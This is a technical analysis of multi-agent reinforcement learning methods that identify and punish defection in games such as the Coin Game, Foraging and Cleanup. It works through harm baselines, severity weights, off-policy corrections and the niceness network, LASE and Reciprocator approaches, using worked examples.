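The objective is strictly concave for $\beta > 0$, so this is the only maximum. Adding the same amount to every $R(a)$ does not move the maximum, so only the differences in $R$ between $j$'s options matter.

Suppose blue has four moves and one lands on a red coin, so that $R = (-2, 0, 0, 0)$, and let $\beta = 1$. The four exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10.39. The harmful move gets $7.39/10.39 = 0.71$ and each of the others gets 0.096. The threshold is 0.25, so the predictor flags only the harmful move.

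### What the threshold flags

Write $K$ for the number of actions $j$ has. Putting the formula for $\sigma$ into the rule $\sigma(a) > 1/K$ and rearranging gives

$$R(a) < b_\beta, \qquad b_\beta = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a'} e^{-R(a')/\beta}\Big).$$

This has the same form as the earlier definition of harm, with immediate reward in place of the action value and $b_\beta$ as the harm baseline. For very large $\beta$, $b_\beta$ approaches the plain average of the $R$ values, and the predictor flags every action that is worse than average for the observer. As $\beta$ shrinks, $b_\beta$ falls towards the lowest $R$, until only the worst action is below it. In the Coin Game example with $\beta = 1$, the baseline is −0.95 and the average is −0.5.

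The choice of $\beta$ doesn't affect which move gets flagged when only one move is harmful, but it does when harmful moves differ in severity. Suppose blue could also step onto a different kind of coin that makes red lose only 1 point, so that $R = (-2, -1, 0, 0)$.

| $\beta$ | Baseline $b_\beta$ | $\sigma$ for −2 | $\sigma$ for −1 | $\sigma$ for each 0 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −2 only |
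| 1 | −1.11 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | −2 only |
| 2 | −0.93 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −2 and −1 |
| 10 | −0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 | −2 and −1 |

The switch happens at $\beta = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44. Below that value, the predictor doesn't flag blue for taking the 1-point coin if a 2-point coin is also within reach, because the worse option draws probability away from the milder one. It would flag the same theft if the 2-point coin weren't there, and a target that learned this could exploit it.

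So $\beta$ partly determines what counts as defection, in addition to its stated purpose of keeping the distribution from collapsing. It is also in the same units as the reward, so a value that is small relative to the 6 points from a cleared snow pile is large relative to the 0.6 that a contribution adds in the public goods game. Tang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

For any $\beta$, the worst action falls below the baseline unless all of $j$'s actions are equally good for the observer. In the earlier snow example, only one of the target's five actions clears a pile, which gives the observer 6 points. At the optimum, each of the other four has a probability of $1/(4 + e^{-6/\beta})$, which is close to 0.25 for small $\beta$ and falls towards 0.2 as $\beta$ grows. This is always above the threshold of 0.2, so the predictor flags all four. An agent that walks past one pile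 on its way to another therefore counts as a defector at that step.

*Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) derives a closely related formula to create computer-game opponents of adjustable strength, since people lose interest in an opponent they can't beat. The opponent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa Q}$, where $Q$ is the player's value and $\kappa$ (written $\beta_{\text{op}}$ in the paper) is a number the designer sets. A very negative $\kappa$ gives Littman's perfect adversary, zero gives random play, and a large positive $\kappa$ gives a perfect helper. APC's $\sigma$ is the case $\kappa = -1/\beta$ with the immediate reward in place of $Q$, except that APC's adversary also knows everyone else's actions at that step.

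Their player has to rate its own actions without knowing the opponent's, so it uses a "certainty equivalent", a single number that summarizes the opponent's possible replies. For $\kappa = -1/\beta$, this number has the same formula as $b_\beta$. This gives the APC threshold a fairly natural interpretation, in which the observer flags an action that leaves it worse off than the situation would be worth against an adversary that tries only weakly to reduce its reward.

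Grau-Moya and colleagues also estimated $\kappa$ from an opponent's recorded actions by finding the value that makes those actions most probable. On a 5 × 6 grid, for opponents with true values of 5 and −10, the estimates reached the right value from three different starting points. Unlike this estimate, APC's $\beta$ is a fixed setting and carries no information about $j$.

### How severe is a defection?

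Tang and colleagues want harsher punishment for worse defections, so when the observer punishes, it scales both the fine and its own cost by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 for actions that the predictor doesn't flag. For the others, it is

$$w(a) = \frac{\sigma(a)}{\max_{a'} \sigma(a')} = e^{-(R(a) - R_{\min})/\beta},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the observer's reward under the worst action available to $j$. The second expression follows from the formula for $\sigma$.

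The worst action always gets a weight of 1, even if it barely reduces the observer's reward. At $\beta = 1$, the harmful move gets this weight under both $R = (-2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $R = (-0.01, 0, 0, 0)$, although in the second case its $\sigma$ is 0.252, barely over the threshold of 0.25. The target would incur the full fine for reducing the observer's reward by 0.01. Severity is therefore comparable only among the actions open to $j$ in one situation.

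This could matter a lot with a real network, whose outputs are never exactly right. On most steps of the Coin Game, blue isn't next to a red coin, and all four of its moves are equally harmless to red. The ideal output is 0.25 for each move, which doesn't exceed the threshold. If the network outputs 0.251 for one move, the predictor flags it and gives it full weight. A small margin above $1/K$ would prevent this, but Tang and colleagues don't mention one or report how often the predictor flags harmless moves in the Coin Game.

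The weight can also jump. In the example with two kinds of coin, the weight for taking the 1-point coin goes from 0 to 0.5 as $\beta$ rises past 1.44. For a fixed $\beta$, a tiny change in the rewards can cause the same jump.

The loss of scale comes from dividing by the maximum, since $\sigma$ itself still contains the size of the harm. From the formulas above,

$$b_\beta - R(a) = \beta \log\big(K \sigma(a)\big),$$

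which is how far the action leaves the observer below the baseline, in points. This gives 1.05 for the 2-point theft and 0.0075 for the hundredth of a point. An observer that scaled its fines by this quantity could compare offences across situations, although it would need to know $\beta$ and would depend on the network's probabilities being accurate as well as correctly ordered.

### The tests with graded defections

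Tang and colleagues tested the severity weights in modified versions of the public goods game and Stag Hunt. In the public goods game, they added two partial contributions. They labelled the four options "D", "C-0.1", "C-0.2" and "C" but didn't explain the numbers. Players could most likely contribute nothing, 0.1, 0.2 or the full endowment of 1, since if "C-0.1" meant a full contribution less 0.1, a contribution of 0.9 would have received a harsher weight than one of 0.8.

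Each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every player, so contributions of 0.1 and 0.2 give the observer 0.06 and 0.12 more than no contribution does. On this reading of the formula, the weights should be $e^{-0.06/\beta}$ and $e^{-0.12/\beta}$, so the second should be the square of the first. Tang and colleagues report 0.79 for the first, which predicts $0.79^2 \approx 0.62$ for the second, but they report 0.70.

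In Stag Hunt, the modified actions are hunting a hare with an additional payoff reduction of 0.2 or 0.3. Tang and colleagues don't say whose payoff is reduced. If it is the observer's, two of the three kinds of hare-hunting have payoffs 0.1 and 0.3 higher than the worst one, so the third weight should be the cube of the second.

| Game | Action of the target | Reported weight | Weight from the formula |
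|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | 1 | 1 |
| | Contribute 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.79 (used to fit $\beta$) |
| | Contribute 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| | Contribute everything | 0 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Hare, with a reduction of 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hare, with a reduction of 0.2 | 0.543 | 0.543 (used to fit $\beta$) |
| | Ordinary hare | 0.360 | 0.16 |
| | Other actions | 0 | 0, if harmless enough |

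The formula values of 0.62 and 0.16 don't include the effect of the threshold. A contribution of 0.2 would have a $\sigma$ of about 0.249, just under the threshold of 0.25, so an exactly optimal predictor might not flag it.

The weights are in the right order in both games, and full contributors escape punishment, but the mildest flagged action gets a higher weight than the formula allows. Averaging may be one reason. Tang and colleagues run every experiment with five random seeds, and if some networks ended up with sharper distributions than others, the average weight for the milder offence would exceed the square or cube of the other average. In the public goods game, though, the networks would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole gap. The predictors may also not have fully converged, or the training data may have distorted them.

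The reported weights imply a $\beta$ of 0.25 or 0.34 in the public goods game and 0.16 or 0.29 in Stag Hunt, depending on which weight one uses. These figures are rough and depend on how one reads the labels, but they suggest that $\beta$ was well below 1.

Both tests compare actions within a single kind of decision, where the weight is meaningful, rather than a serious offence in one situation with a trivial one in another. If players in the public goods game could only contribute 0.2 or everything, contributing 0.2 would be the worst action available, and its weight would rise from 0.70 to 1 even though the observer would lose no more reward than before.

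### Whose actions does the predictor learn from?

The objective averages over actions drawn from $\sigma$, the imaginary adversary's choices, but the observer has no such data. Tang and colleagues train the predictor on trajectories from a replay buffer, a store of past play, which records the actions $j$ actually took. When blue stepped right, red saw the result of that step but learned nothing directly about what would happen if blue stepped left.

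Reinforcement learning calls this the off-policy problem. The standard way to improve a distribution by trial and error, the policy gradient, raises or lowers the probability of each sampled action according to the result. For the first term of the predictor's objective, it is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[-R(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[-R(a)\, \nabla \log \sigma(a)\big].$$

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, which deals with the training of language models, note that one can't just put another policy's samples into this expression and still get the true gradient. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. If $\pi^j(a)$ is the probability that $j$ takes action $a$ in the situation at hand, then

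$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[-R(a)\, \nabla \log \sigma(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^j}\Big[\frac{\sigma(a)}{\pi^j(a)}\,\big(-R(a)\big)\, \nabla \log \sigma(a)\Big].$$

For a long sequence, the weight is a product of many such ratios, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the sequence's length. APC avoids this growth because its objective covers only one step.

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that importance sampling assumes the policy that generated the data is known and could have picked any action. Under decentralised training, $i$ doesn't know $\pi^j$ and would have to estimate it from $j$'s past actions, so the predictor would still need an ordinary forecast of $j$.

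#### What happens without the weights

Suppose the observer skips the weights and treats $j$'s recorded actions as if they came from $\sigma$. Take the Coin Game case again, with $R = (-2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $\beta = 1$, and let blue take the red coin with probability $q$ when it is next to one. Setting the unweighted gradient to zero, including the entropy term, gives

$$2q = \sigma_1 \log \frac{3\sigma_1}{1 - \sigma_1},$$

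where $\sigma_1$ is the predictor's probability for the harmful move. The right answer is 0.71. The unweighted predictor ends at 0.80 if blue always takes the coin, 0.48 if it does so a quarter of the time, and 0.31 if it does so one time in twenty. It reaches 0.71 only if blue happens to behave exactly like the imaginary adversary. The move costs red 2 points every time, but the predictor's score for it now depends on blue's habits. In this example it still flags the right move.

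In the public goods game, the predictor can learn to rate the wrong action as harmful. Suppose $i$ and the three other players contribute. The observer then gains 1.4 if $j$ free-rides and 2 if $j$ contributes. Both rewards are positive and enter the objective with a minus sign, so training lowers the probability of every recorded action, and does so more often for frequent actions. If $j$ free-rides 90% of the time, the downward push is $0.9 \times 1.4 = 1.26$ on free-riding and $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ on contributing. Starting from equal probabilities, the predictor moves towards rating *contributing* as the harmful action. This happens whenever $j$ free-rides more than about 59% of the time, which is when the observer most needs the predictor to work.

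Subtracting a constant from the reward, called a baseline (unrelated to the harm baseline), corrects the direction of the update. The average recorded reward here is 1.46. With that average subtracted, free-riding gives the observer a slightly negative reward and contributing gives a large positive one, so the probability moves in the right direction. When the samples come from the policy being trained, such a baseline only reduces noise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that with another policy's data, the choice of baseline also affects the result.

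*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) provides some evidence from another field on how much the weights matter. It trained a retrieval system on data from a different policy, with and without importance weights. Without them, the system's own policy had lower estimated performance, but it reproduced the successful actions in the data better. A defection predictor with the same fault would drift towards describing what $j$ usually does.

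The weights make training noisy when harmful actions are rare. If blue takes a red coin 1% of the time and $\sigma$ is 0.71, each recorded theft counts 71 times, so a few events dominate training. The retrieval experiments capped the weights to limit this noise. In a defection predictor, a cap would most reduce the weights of rare thefts, which are the events the predictor has to learn about.

#### A correction that doesn't need the target's policy

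Cao and colleagues describe another solution, which turns out to fit APC rather well. They study objectives with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. APC's entropy bonus is such a penalty, up to a constant, with the uniform distribution as the reference. For each recorded action, the observer would compute

$$g(a) = -r^i - \beta \log\big(K\sigma(a)\big),$$

subtract the average of $g$ over the recorded actions in the same situation, and use the result in place of $-R(a)$ in the unweighted gradient, with no separate entropy term. At the optimal $\sigma$, the expected value of $g$ is the same for every action. In the Coin Game case, it is $2 - 1.05 = 0.95$ for the harmful move and $0 + 0.95 = 0.95$ for each harmless one. After subtracting the average, nothing is left to push $\sigma$ away from the optimum, however often $j$ takes each action.

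This removes the need to know $\pi^j$, but it requires an average over repeats of the same situation. Language-model training can generate many answers to one prompt and average over them. In a grid game, the same observation and set of actions may never occur twice, so the observer would probably need a second network to estimate the average.

#### Actions the target never takes

Neither correction can supply the reward for an action that $j$ never takes. With importance weights, the missing action drops out of the reward term, which has the same effect as recording a reward of 0 for it. In the Coin Game, a theft that never happened would therefore look harmless. In the public goods game, if $j$ has always free-ridden, the observer has seen a reward of 1.4 for free-riding and has no observation for contributing. The missing reward is treated as 0, which is lower than 1.4, so with $\beta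 = 1$ the predictor would give contributing a probability of 0.80, and $i$ would flag $j$'s first contribution as a defection.

A neural network can sometimes fill such gaps from similar situations. If blue has taken red coins elsewhere on the board, the network may recognise the same behaviour near a coin in a new position. But if no agent in the data has done anything similar, the network has nothing to generalise from, and a frozen predictor can't learn the behaviour later.

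Having the agents move uniformly at random while filling the buffer would help a great deal, because every action would have a known probability of $1/K$, the importance weight would be $K\sigma(a)$, and every action would appear in any situation that came up often enough. APC plausibly collects its data this way, since the predictor converges before policy training. But random agents rarely reach some of the situations that matter, such as two hunters arriving at a stag together.

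The observer could also fit a model of $R$ to the recorded rewards, with $j$'s action as an input, and calculate $\sigma$ from the formula. How often $j$ takes an action would then affect how accurately the model estimates that action's harm, but not the quantity being estimated. In a simulator, one could also replace $j$'s action with the predictor's and observe the resulting reward, but an agent learning only from its own experience cannot do this.

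Tang and colleagues don't say which of these they did. Their objective draws $j$'s action from the predictor, and they describe the training data as recorded trajectories, without mentioning importance weights, a baseline or a model of the reward. In their overview of the method, the predictor trains on the observation, the other agents' actions and the observer's reward. The overview leaves out $j$'s recorded action, which every correction based on recorded play needs. They also don't say which policies generated the data in the buffer. The predictor evidently didn't reverse cooperation and defection in the two games with graded tests, since the offences came out in the right order. Anyone reproducing the method would still have to choose a correction, and in a game where one action is rare, that choice could determine whether the predictor flags it.

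## Measuring delayed harm with value estimates

In Foraging, a special agent that harvests a forbidden berry permanently lowers the value of common berries from 3 points to 1. The other agents may lose nothing at that step, but they get 2 fewer points for every common berry they pick later. Tang and colleagues' predictor learns only from the current step's reward, so as written it shouldn't detect this harm. Its LSTM layer doesn't help, because it only adds information from earlier steps, and the harm comes in later ones.

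Tang and colleagues nevertheless report that APC stopped special agents from harvesting forbidden berries and earned the highest total reward of the methods they compared. Foraging isn't an easy game. The method that mixes agents' rewards did well in the Coin Game but did worse than plain independent learners in Foraging.

### The unexplained success in Foraging

When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised network, the total reward in Foraging fell from 439 to 61. Spoiled berries can't account for the whole drop. A berry is worth at most 4 points, so the APC agents must have picked at least 110 berries, and even 110 spoiled berries would have brought in 110 points. The agents with random predictors must therefore have picked far fewer berries. In Stag Hunt, where a single hare is worth 1 point, the same change cut the total from 19 to 0.014. Badly aimed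 fines apparently stopped the agents from foraging or hunting, so the lower rewards are weak evidence that the trained predictor recognises delayed harm, such as that from picking the forbidden berry.

Still, lucky errors probably don't explain the success. Each agent trains its own network, so chance errors would fall on different actions in different networks and wouldn't specifically deter agents from picking forbidden berries. Deterrence also takes at least two observers when a special agent can pick common berries instead, because a forbidden berry is worth 1 point more than a common one and the fine in Foraging is at most 0.7 per punisher.

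The order of events within a step might explain the result. If the value of common berries drops before the other agents collect theirs, an observer that collects one in the same step gets 1 point instead of 3, so its immediate reward reflects a small part of the harm.

The predictor could also have learned from a correlation. Suppose the observer picks a common berry and can't see whether the berries have already lost value. Agents that harvest one forbidden berry will often harvest more, so most recorded harvests happen after the first one has already lowered the berries' value. If 90% of them do, the observer's average reward at the time of a harvest is 1.2. If the berries have lost value only half the time when the special agent does something else, the average reward at those times is 2. A network that fits these averages would rate the harvest as harmful, because a harvest is a sign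 that the berries have probably lost value already. It would flag the right kind of action, but it would flag later harvests, which do no further harm, as readily as the first.

A third possibility is that the code used a longer-term return instead of the immediate reward in the published objective. Tang and colleagues don't discuss how a one-step objective could reflect a later loss, so the result remains unexplained.

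A value estimate would capture the delayed harm directly. Suppose the observer picks a common berry every 10 steps, the game goes on indefinitely, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Its future berries are worth a discounted total of 28.4 points if they keep their value and 9.5 if they don't. The first forbidden harvest therefore lowers the observer's action value by 18.9, even though the observer's immediate reward is unchanged. If APC's predictor used $Q$ instead of the immediate reward, it would have the same ideal form as before and would flag this harvest.

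### The niceness network

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces a harm measure of this kind, called a niceness network. In the experiments, an "innovator" learns only from its own reward, while an "imitator" also receives a bonus for treating others about as well, or as badly, as the innovator does. The imitator is the observer $i$ and the innovator is the target $j$.

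Let $G^i_t$ be the observer's discounted return from step $t$ onwards. The network learns two forecasts of it from the target's state $s^j$ and action $a^j$:

$$V(s^j_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G^i_t \mid s^j_t\big], \qquad Q(s^j_t, a^j_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G^i_t \mid s^j_t, a^j_t\big].$$

The niceness of an action is the difference between them,

$$n(s^j_t, a^j_t) = Q(s^j_t, a^j_t) - V(s^j_t).$$

The action's estimated effect on the observer is negative if it leaves the observer worse off than the target's usual behaviour in that state, which is the baseline for harm.

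The network learns both forecasts with an algorithm called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. The observer could wait until the end of a game and compare its forecast with the return it actually got, but that return also depends on everything else that happened in between. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects each forecast using the next reward and the forecast that follows. TD(λ) mixes the two approaches by moving the forecast towards

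$$G^{\lambda}_t = r^i_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s^j_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big].$$

This target contains only the next reward and the next forecast when $\lambda = 0$, and all the rewards up to the end of the game when $\lambda = 1$. Eccles and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.9$ in the Coin Game and 0.95 in Cleanup and Harvest. They also used a lower discount factor for these forecasts in the Coin Game, 0.9 instead of 0.99. A loss 20 steps away counts for 12% of its size with a discount factor of 0.9 and 82% with 0.99, so the higher discount factor matters in games with delayed harm.

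To judge a whole stretch of behaviour $T$, the observer adds up the niceness of each action and gives older actions less weight:

$$N(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho^{\,t-k}\, n(s_k, a_k).$$

The memory constant $\rho$ was 0.95 in every experiment, so an action loses half its weight after about 14 steps. With a higher value, the imitator would take longer to resume cooperating after another agent defects.

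The imitator's bonus, which is never positive, is

$$r_{\text{int}} = -\big(N(T^i) - N(T^j)\big)^2,$$

where $T^i$ is its own recent behaviour and $T^j$ is the innovator's. Suppose a blue innovator takes a red coin, which makes $N(T^j)$ negative. The red imitator can now bring the two scores closer together by taking a blue coin. Because the difference is squared, red also loses reward for being nicer than blue. Eccles and colleagues scale the bonus so that it makes up a fixed proportion of the total reward.

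#### What the method requires

To calculate $N(T^i)$, the imitator needs to estimate how its own actions affect the innovator, whose rewards it can't see. It does this by feeding its own states and actions into the network it trained on the innovator's. The two agents therefore need the same actions, the same payoffs and the same kind of view. In the Coin Game, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view to make the players interchangeable. They note that the method doesn't apply to asymmetric games, which would rule out Foraging, where only some agents can harvest forbidden berries. But the imitator needs symmetry only to score itself. It could still use $n$ to score the innovator in an asymmetric game, because that score depends only on the imitator's own rewards.

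The need for the target's states is a more serious problem. Eccles and colleagues point out that people seem to infer others' states and actions automatically, and they leave building this ability into the agents to later work. Without it, an observer with only its own partial view doesn't have these inputs.

As with APC's predictor, the network's estimates are unreliable for actions that the target rarely takes, so the imitator's own niceness score means little when it takes one. Eccles and colleagues therefore have the imitator estimate the innovator's policy, $\hat\pi^j$, and add a penalty proportional to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^i, \hat\pi^j)$, a measure of how far the imitator's policy departs from that estimate. The penalty discourages actions that the network scores unreliably, and it also leads the imitator to copy some of the innovator's behaviour directly.

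### Results in the Coin Game, Cleanup and Harvest

Eccles and colleagues compared the niceness network with hand-written scores for the same purpose. The hand-written score was −1 for taking the other agent's coin in the Coin Game and +1 for removing waste in Cleanup. In Harvest, the score for picking an apple was the number of other apples close to it, up to 3.

With either kind of score, a selfish innovator and an imitator earned more together in the Coin Game than two selfish agents did, and more of the coins went to the agent of the matching colour. Their cooperation still fell well short of the near-perfect level reached by Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, which trains a cooperative and a selfish policy in advance and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think the sharp switch gives the selfish partner a clearer signal to learn from than gradual matching does.

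Niceness scores are reported only for the Coin Game. Over 100 games with the trained agents, the average score was −0.35 for taking the imitator's coin, −0.004 for the innovator taking its own coin and 0.007 for moves that picked up nothing. So the network identified the harmful action without any label. The score is much smaller than the 2 points the imitator loses, probably in part because of the habit baseline. If the innovator stands next to the imitator's coin and takes it with probability $q$, then $V$ already includes an expected loss of $2q$, and taking the coin scores only $-2(1-q)$. A score of −0.35 would correspond to $q \approx 0.83$, but this estimate is rough because it ignores later rewards and errors in the network. The network also gave negative scores to moves that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coin, so some of the loss was already counted before the coin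 was taken.

In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators. The group cleaned and earned much more than a group of selfish agents, and the niceness network did almost as well as the hand-written score. In a typical game, the innovator occasionally went to clean and several imitators joined it. Cleaning earns no immediate reward, so a score that used only immediate reward could not have supported this behavior.

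Eccles and colleagues then removed parts of the method in Cleanup. With only the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy, the group did no better than selfish agents, so copying behaviour wasn't enough. With only the niceness bonus, some runs succeeded, but the results were less consistent. In another test, they put together several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean, without imitators, and let them keep learning. Cleaning and total reward soon fell, so the innovator had been cleaning because of the imitators' responses.

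They also measured how strongly agents influenced each other, using a separate network that predicted each agent's next action. In that network, the connection from innovator to imitator had a strength of 0.97 with the hand-written score and 0.35 with the niceness network, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents. The niceness network seems to have produced a much weaker response to the innovator, even though the group's total reward was nearly as high.

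Harvest is the closest of the three games to Foraging, because the harm from overpicking comes only later. Selfish agents emptied the patches early. Their average picking time was a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway for perfectly even picking. Groups with a niceness network started the same way, but later in training they spread their picking over more of the game and their total reward rose again. The hand-written score led to a faster and larger recovery. Eccles and colleagues suggest that learning becomes easier once apples are scarce, since each agent's picking then has a larger effect on the others. They didn't repeat the removal tests in Harvest, so it is less certain how much of the improvement there came from the niceness scores.

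### LASE and Reciprocators

The niceness network's $Q$ depends only on the target's state and action, so it averages over all other agents' actions. In a larger group, this makes it hard to tell whose action caused the harm. Two later methods use a $Q$ that takes the joint action as input and vary only the target's action, which separates the target's contribution from the others'.

Kong and colleagues use such a comparison to decide how much of its reward an agent should give away. Their method, LASE, has agent $i$ give agent $j$ the fraction

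$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q^i(o^i, a^j, a^{-j}) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi^j(a')\, Q^i(o^i, a', a^{-j})}{(N-1)\big(\max_{a'} Q^i(o^i, a', a^{-j}) - \min_{a'} Q^i(o^i, a', a^{-j})\big)}$$

of its reward, where $\hat\pi^j$ is $i$'s estimate of $j$'s policy. The numerator compares what $j$ did with what $i$ expected it to do. The denominator removes the scale of the rewards and keeps the gifts from adding up to more than the agent has. A negative result becomes 0, so an agent that does harm gets nothing but doesn't have to pay.

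As with APC's severity weights, removing the scale has a drawback: an action that barely helps $i$ can still earn a large gift.

In Cleanup with four LASE agents, the method gave credit for delayed benefits. In the run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game itself. The other three picked apples and gave the cleaner larger shares of their rewards than they gave each other, although its cleaning helped them only after new apples had grown.

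Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use nearly the same comparison to support both reward and retaliation. The influence of $j$ on $i$ is

$$D^{j \to i} = Q^i(s, a^j, a^{-j}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^j(a')\, Q^i(s, a', a^{-j}).$$

Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of what each side has done to the other:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + D^{j \to i}_t - D^{i \to j}_t.$$

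A Reciprocator receives a bonus proportional to $B_{t-1} D^{i \to j}_t$ on top of its ordinary reward. The bonus is positive if the Reciprocator helps an agent with a positive balance or harms one with a negative balance.

Suppose blue takes a red coin for the first time, which changes red's balance with blue from 0 to −2. If red later takes a blue coin and blue didn't expect it to, red's influence on blue is also −2. Red's bonus is $(-2) \times (-2) = 4$, and the balance returns to 0. Taking another blue coin would earn no further bonus. Without the subtraction, red could keep earning bonuses for retaliating against a single theft for the rest of the game.

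Reciprocators did well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and two plain learners end up near −2. Against a plain learner, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06. In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators scored about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate their opponent's parameters.

The method needs far more information than APC does, since Zhou and colleagues let each agent see the full state, all actions and everyone's rewards. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares Reciprocators with other methods, and it also gives the Reciprocators the other agent's actions and its rewards or payoffs. A Reciprocator needs the target's rewards to learn how its own actions affect the target. It doesn't need them to compute $D^{j \to i}$, the part that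 measures harm to the observer.

### Habits or the average action as the baseline

The niceness network and Reciprocators compare an action with what the target usually does, and LASE is designed to make the same comparison using an estimated policy. Averaging over all the actions available to the target gives a different baseline, which can lead to a completely different judgment of a habitual defector.

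In the earlier Coin Game case with four moves, suppose blue takes the red coin with probability $q$ and we count only the immediate reward. The unweighted average over the four moves is still −0.5 for any $q$, but the average weighted by blue's own move probabilities is $-2q$.

| Probability that blue takes the coin | Taking it, against the average action | Taking it, against blue's habits | Leaving it, against blue's habits |
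|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | – |

An agent that always takes the coin scores zero when compared with its own usual behavior, because $Q$ for the only action it takes equals $V$. The score therefore doesn't reflect the 2 points Red loses each time. An agent that takes the coin 95% of the time scores 1.9 when it leaves the coin once. If the baseline is instead the average $Q$ across all available actions, taking the coin always scores −1.5 and leaving it scores 0.5.

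The habit scores also average out to zero for every target. Weighting each score by how often the target takes that action gives

$$\sum_a \pi^j(a)\big(Q(a) - V\big) = V - V = 0.$$

Habit scores only show departures from a pattern, so an observer with accurate estimates can't tell a thief from a cooperator by adding up the scores over a long time.

This matters less for the imitators in Eccles and colleagues' experiments, because they also score their own behaviour against the innovator's habits. If blue always takes red coins, its score is 0. A red imitator that leaves blue's coins alone has a positive score and loses reward for being too nice, so red would still learn to retaliate over the course of training. But blue's thefts wouldn't change its score within a game, and Eccles and colleagues argue that the imitator must respond within a game if the innovator is to learn from it.

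The same thing happens to a steady cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if $i$ expects $j$ to cooperate with probability $\theta$, the LASE formula gives $1 - \theta$ when $j$ cooperates and $-\theta$ when $j$ defects, which LASE then sets to 0. These values don't depend on the payoffs or on what $i$ does. LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, and at that rate an agent that cooperates receives 7% of its partner's reward. An agent that cooperates every time would receive nothing. If the formula compared $j$'s action with the average of the two actions instead, cooperating would always earn 50%.

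Kong and colleagues tested a version of LASE that replaces the habit baseline with the average action. Its agents gave away more in all four games, for example 34% instead of 22% in the Coin Game and 46% instead of 35% in Cleanup, but total rewards changed only slightly. The researchers count the smaller gifts as an advantage of the habit baseline, since gifts are a kind of communication overhead. Both baselines evidently gave enough credit to sustain cooperation in these games.

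Zhou and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they trained a Reciprocator against a plain learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Reciprocator's rate of cooperation repeatedly rose and fell. By their account, the Reciprocator first acts much like tit-for-tat, and the learner settles into cooperating. As the learner's moves become predictable, its measured influence falls to zero and the bonus for reciprocating fades. The Reciprocator then goes back to maximising its own score and exploits the learner. This exploitation and the learner's increasing defection bring the bonus back, and the cycle repeats.

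There are still good reasons to judge an agent against its habits. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) compares an agent's current action with its own average over recent periods. According to the paper, this standard adapts if everyone's behaviour shifts, doesn't require an external definition of good behaviour, and rises when an agent becomes more cooperative, which keeps two agents from responding to each other's favours with ever larger ones.

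The habit baseline is also easier to learn. $V$ is an average of returns the observer has actually received, while the average over all actions requires a $Q$ value even for actions the target never takes. If blue always takes the coin, red has to guess what would have happened otherwise to see that this does harm. The average over actions also depends on how the designer defines them. If blue had eight moves instead of four and still only one was harmful, the baseline would be −0.25 instead of −0.5. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) avoid both baselines by asking what the observer's own cooperative policy would do in the target's place.

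### Why habitual defection can still show up

A habitual defector scores exactly zero only if its behavior never varies and the observer's estimates are up to date. Agents usually keep some randomness, and Kong and colleagues' agents still acted at random 5% of the time late in training. With four possible moves, an agent that otherwise always takes the coin would then take it with probability 0.9625 and score −0.075 each time. An estimation error could easily hide a negative score that small.

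Training the baseline on old data helps more. Zhou and colleagues deliberately use several past episodes, because a baseline that immediately followed the opponent's latest policy would be easy to manipulate. In their Coin Game, the store holds four training episodes, each a large batch of games. Suppose blue leaves red coins alone, then suddenly starts taking every one it can. If the baseline equals the average over the stored episodes, each theft scores −2 in the first episode after the change, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 in the next three, and 0 from the fifth onwards.

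Learning agents usually change more gradually. If blue's probability of taking the coin rises by 0.01 per episode, the baseline is on average 0.025 behind, and blue's average score per opportunity is only −0.05. Over all episodes, these scores add up to −5 on both paths, but the slow path spreads the total over about 100 episodes, which would probably make it much harder for a Reciprocator to respond. A longer memory would make the total more negative, but it would also mean judging blue by policies that blue gave up long ago.

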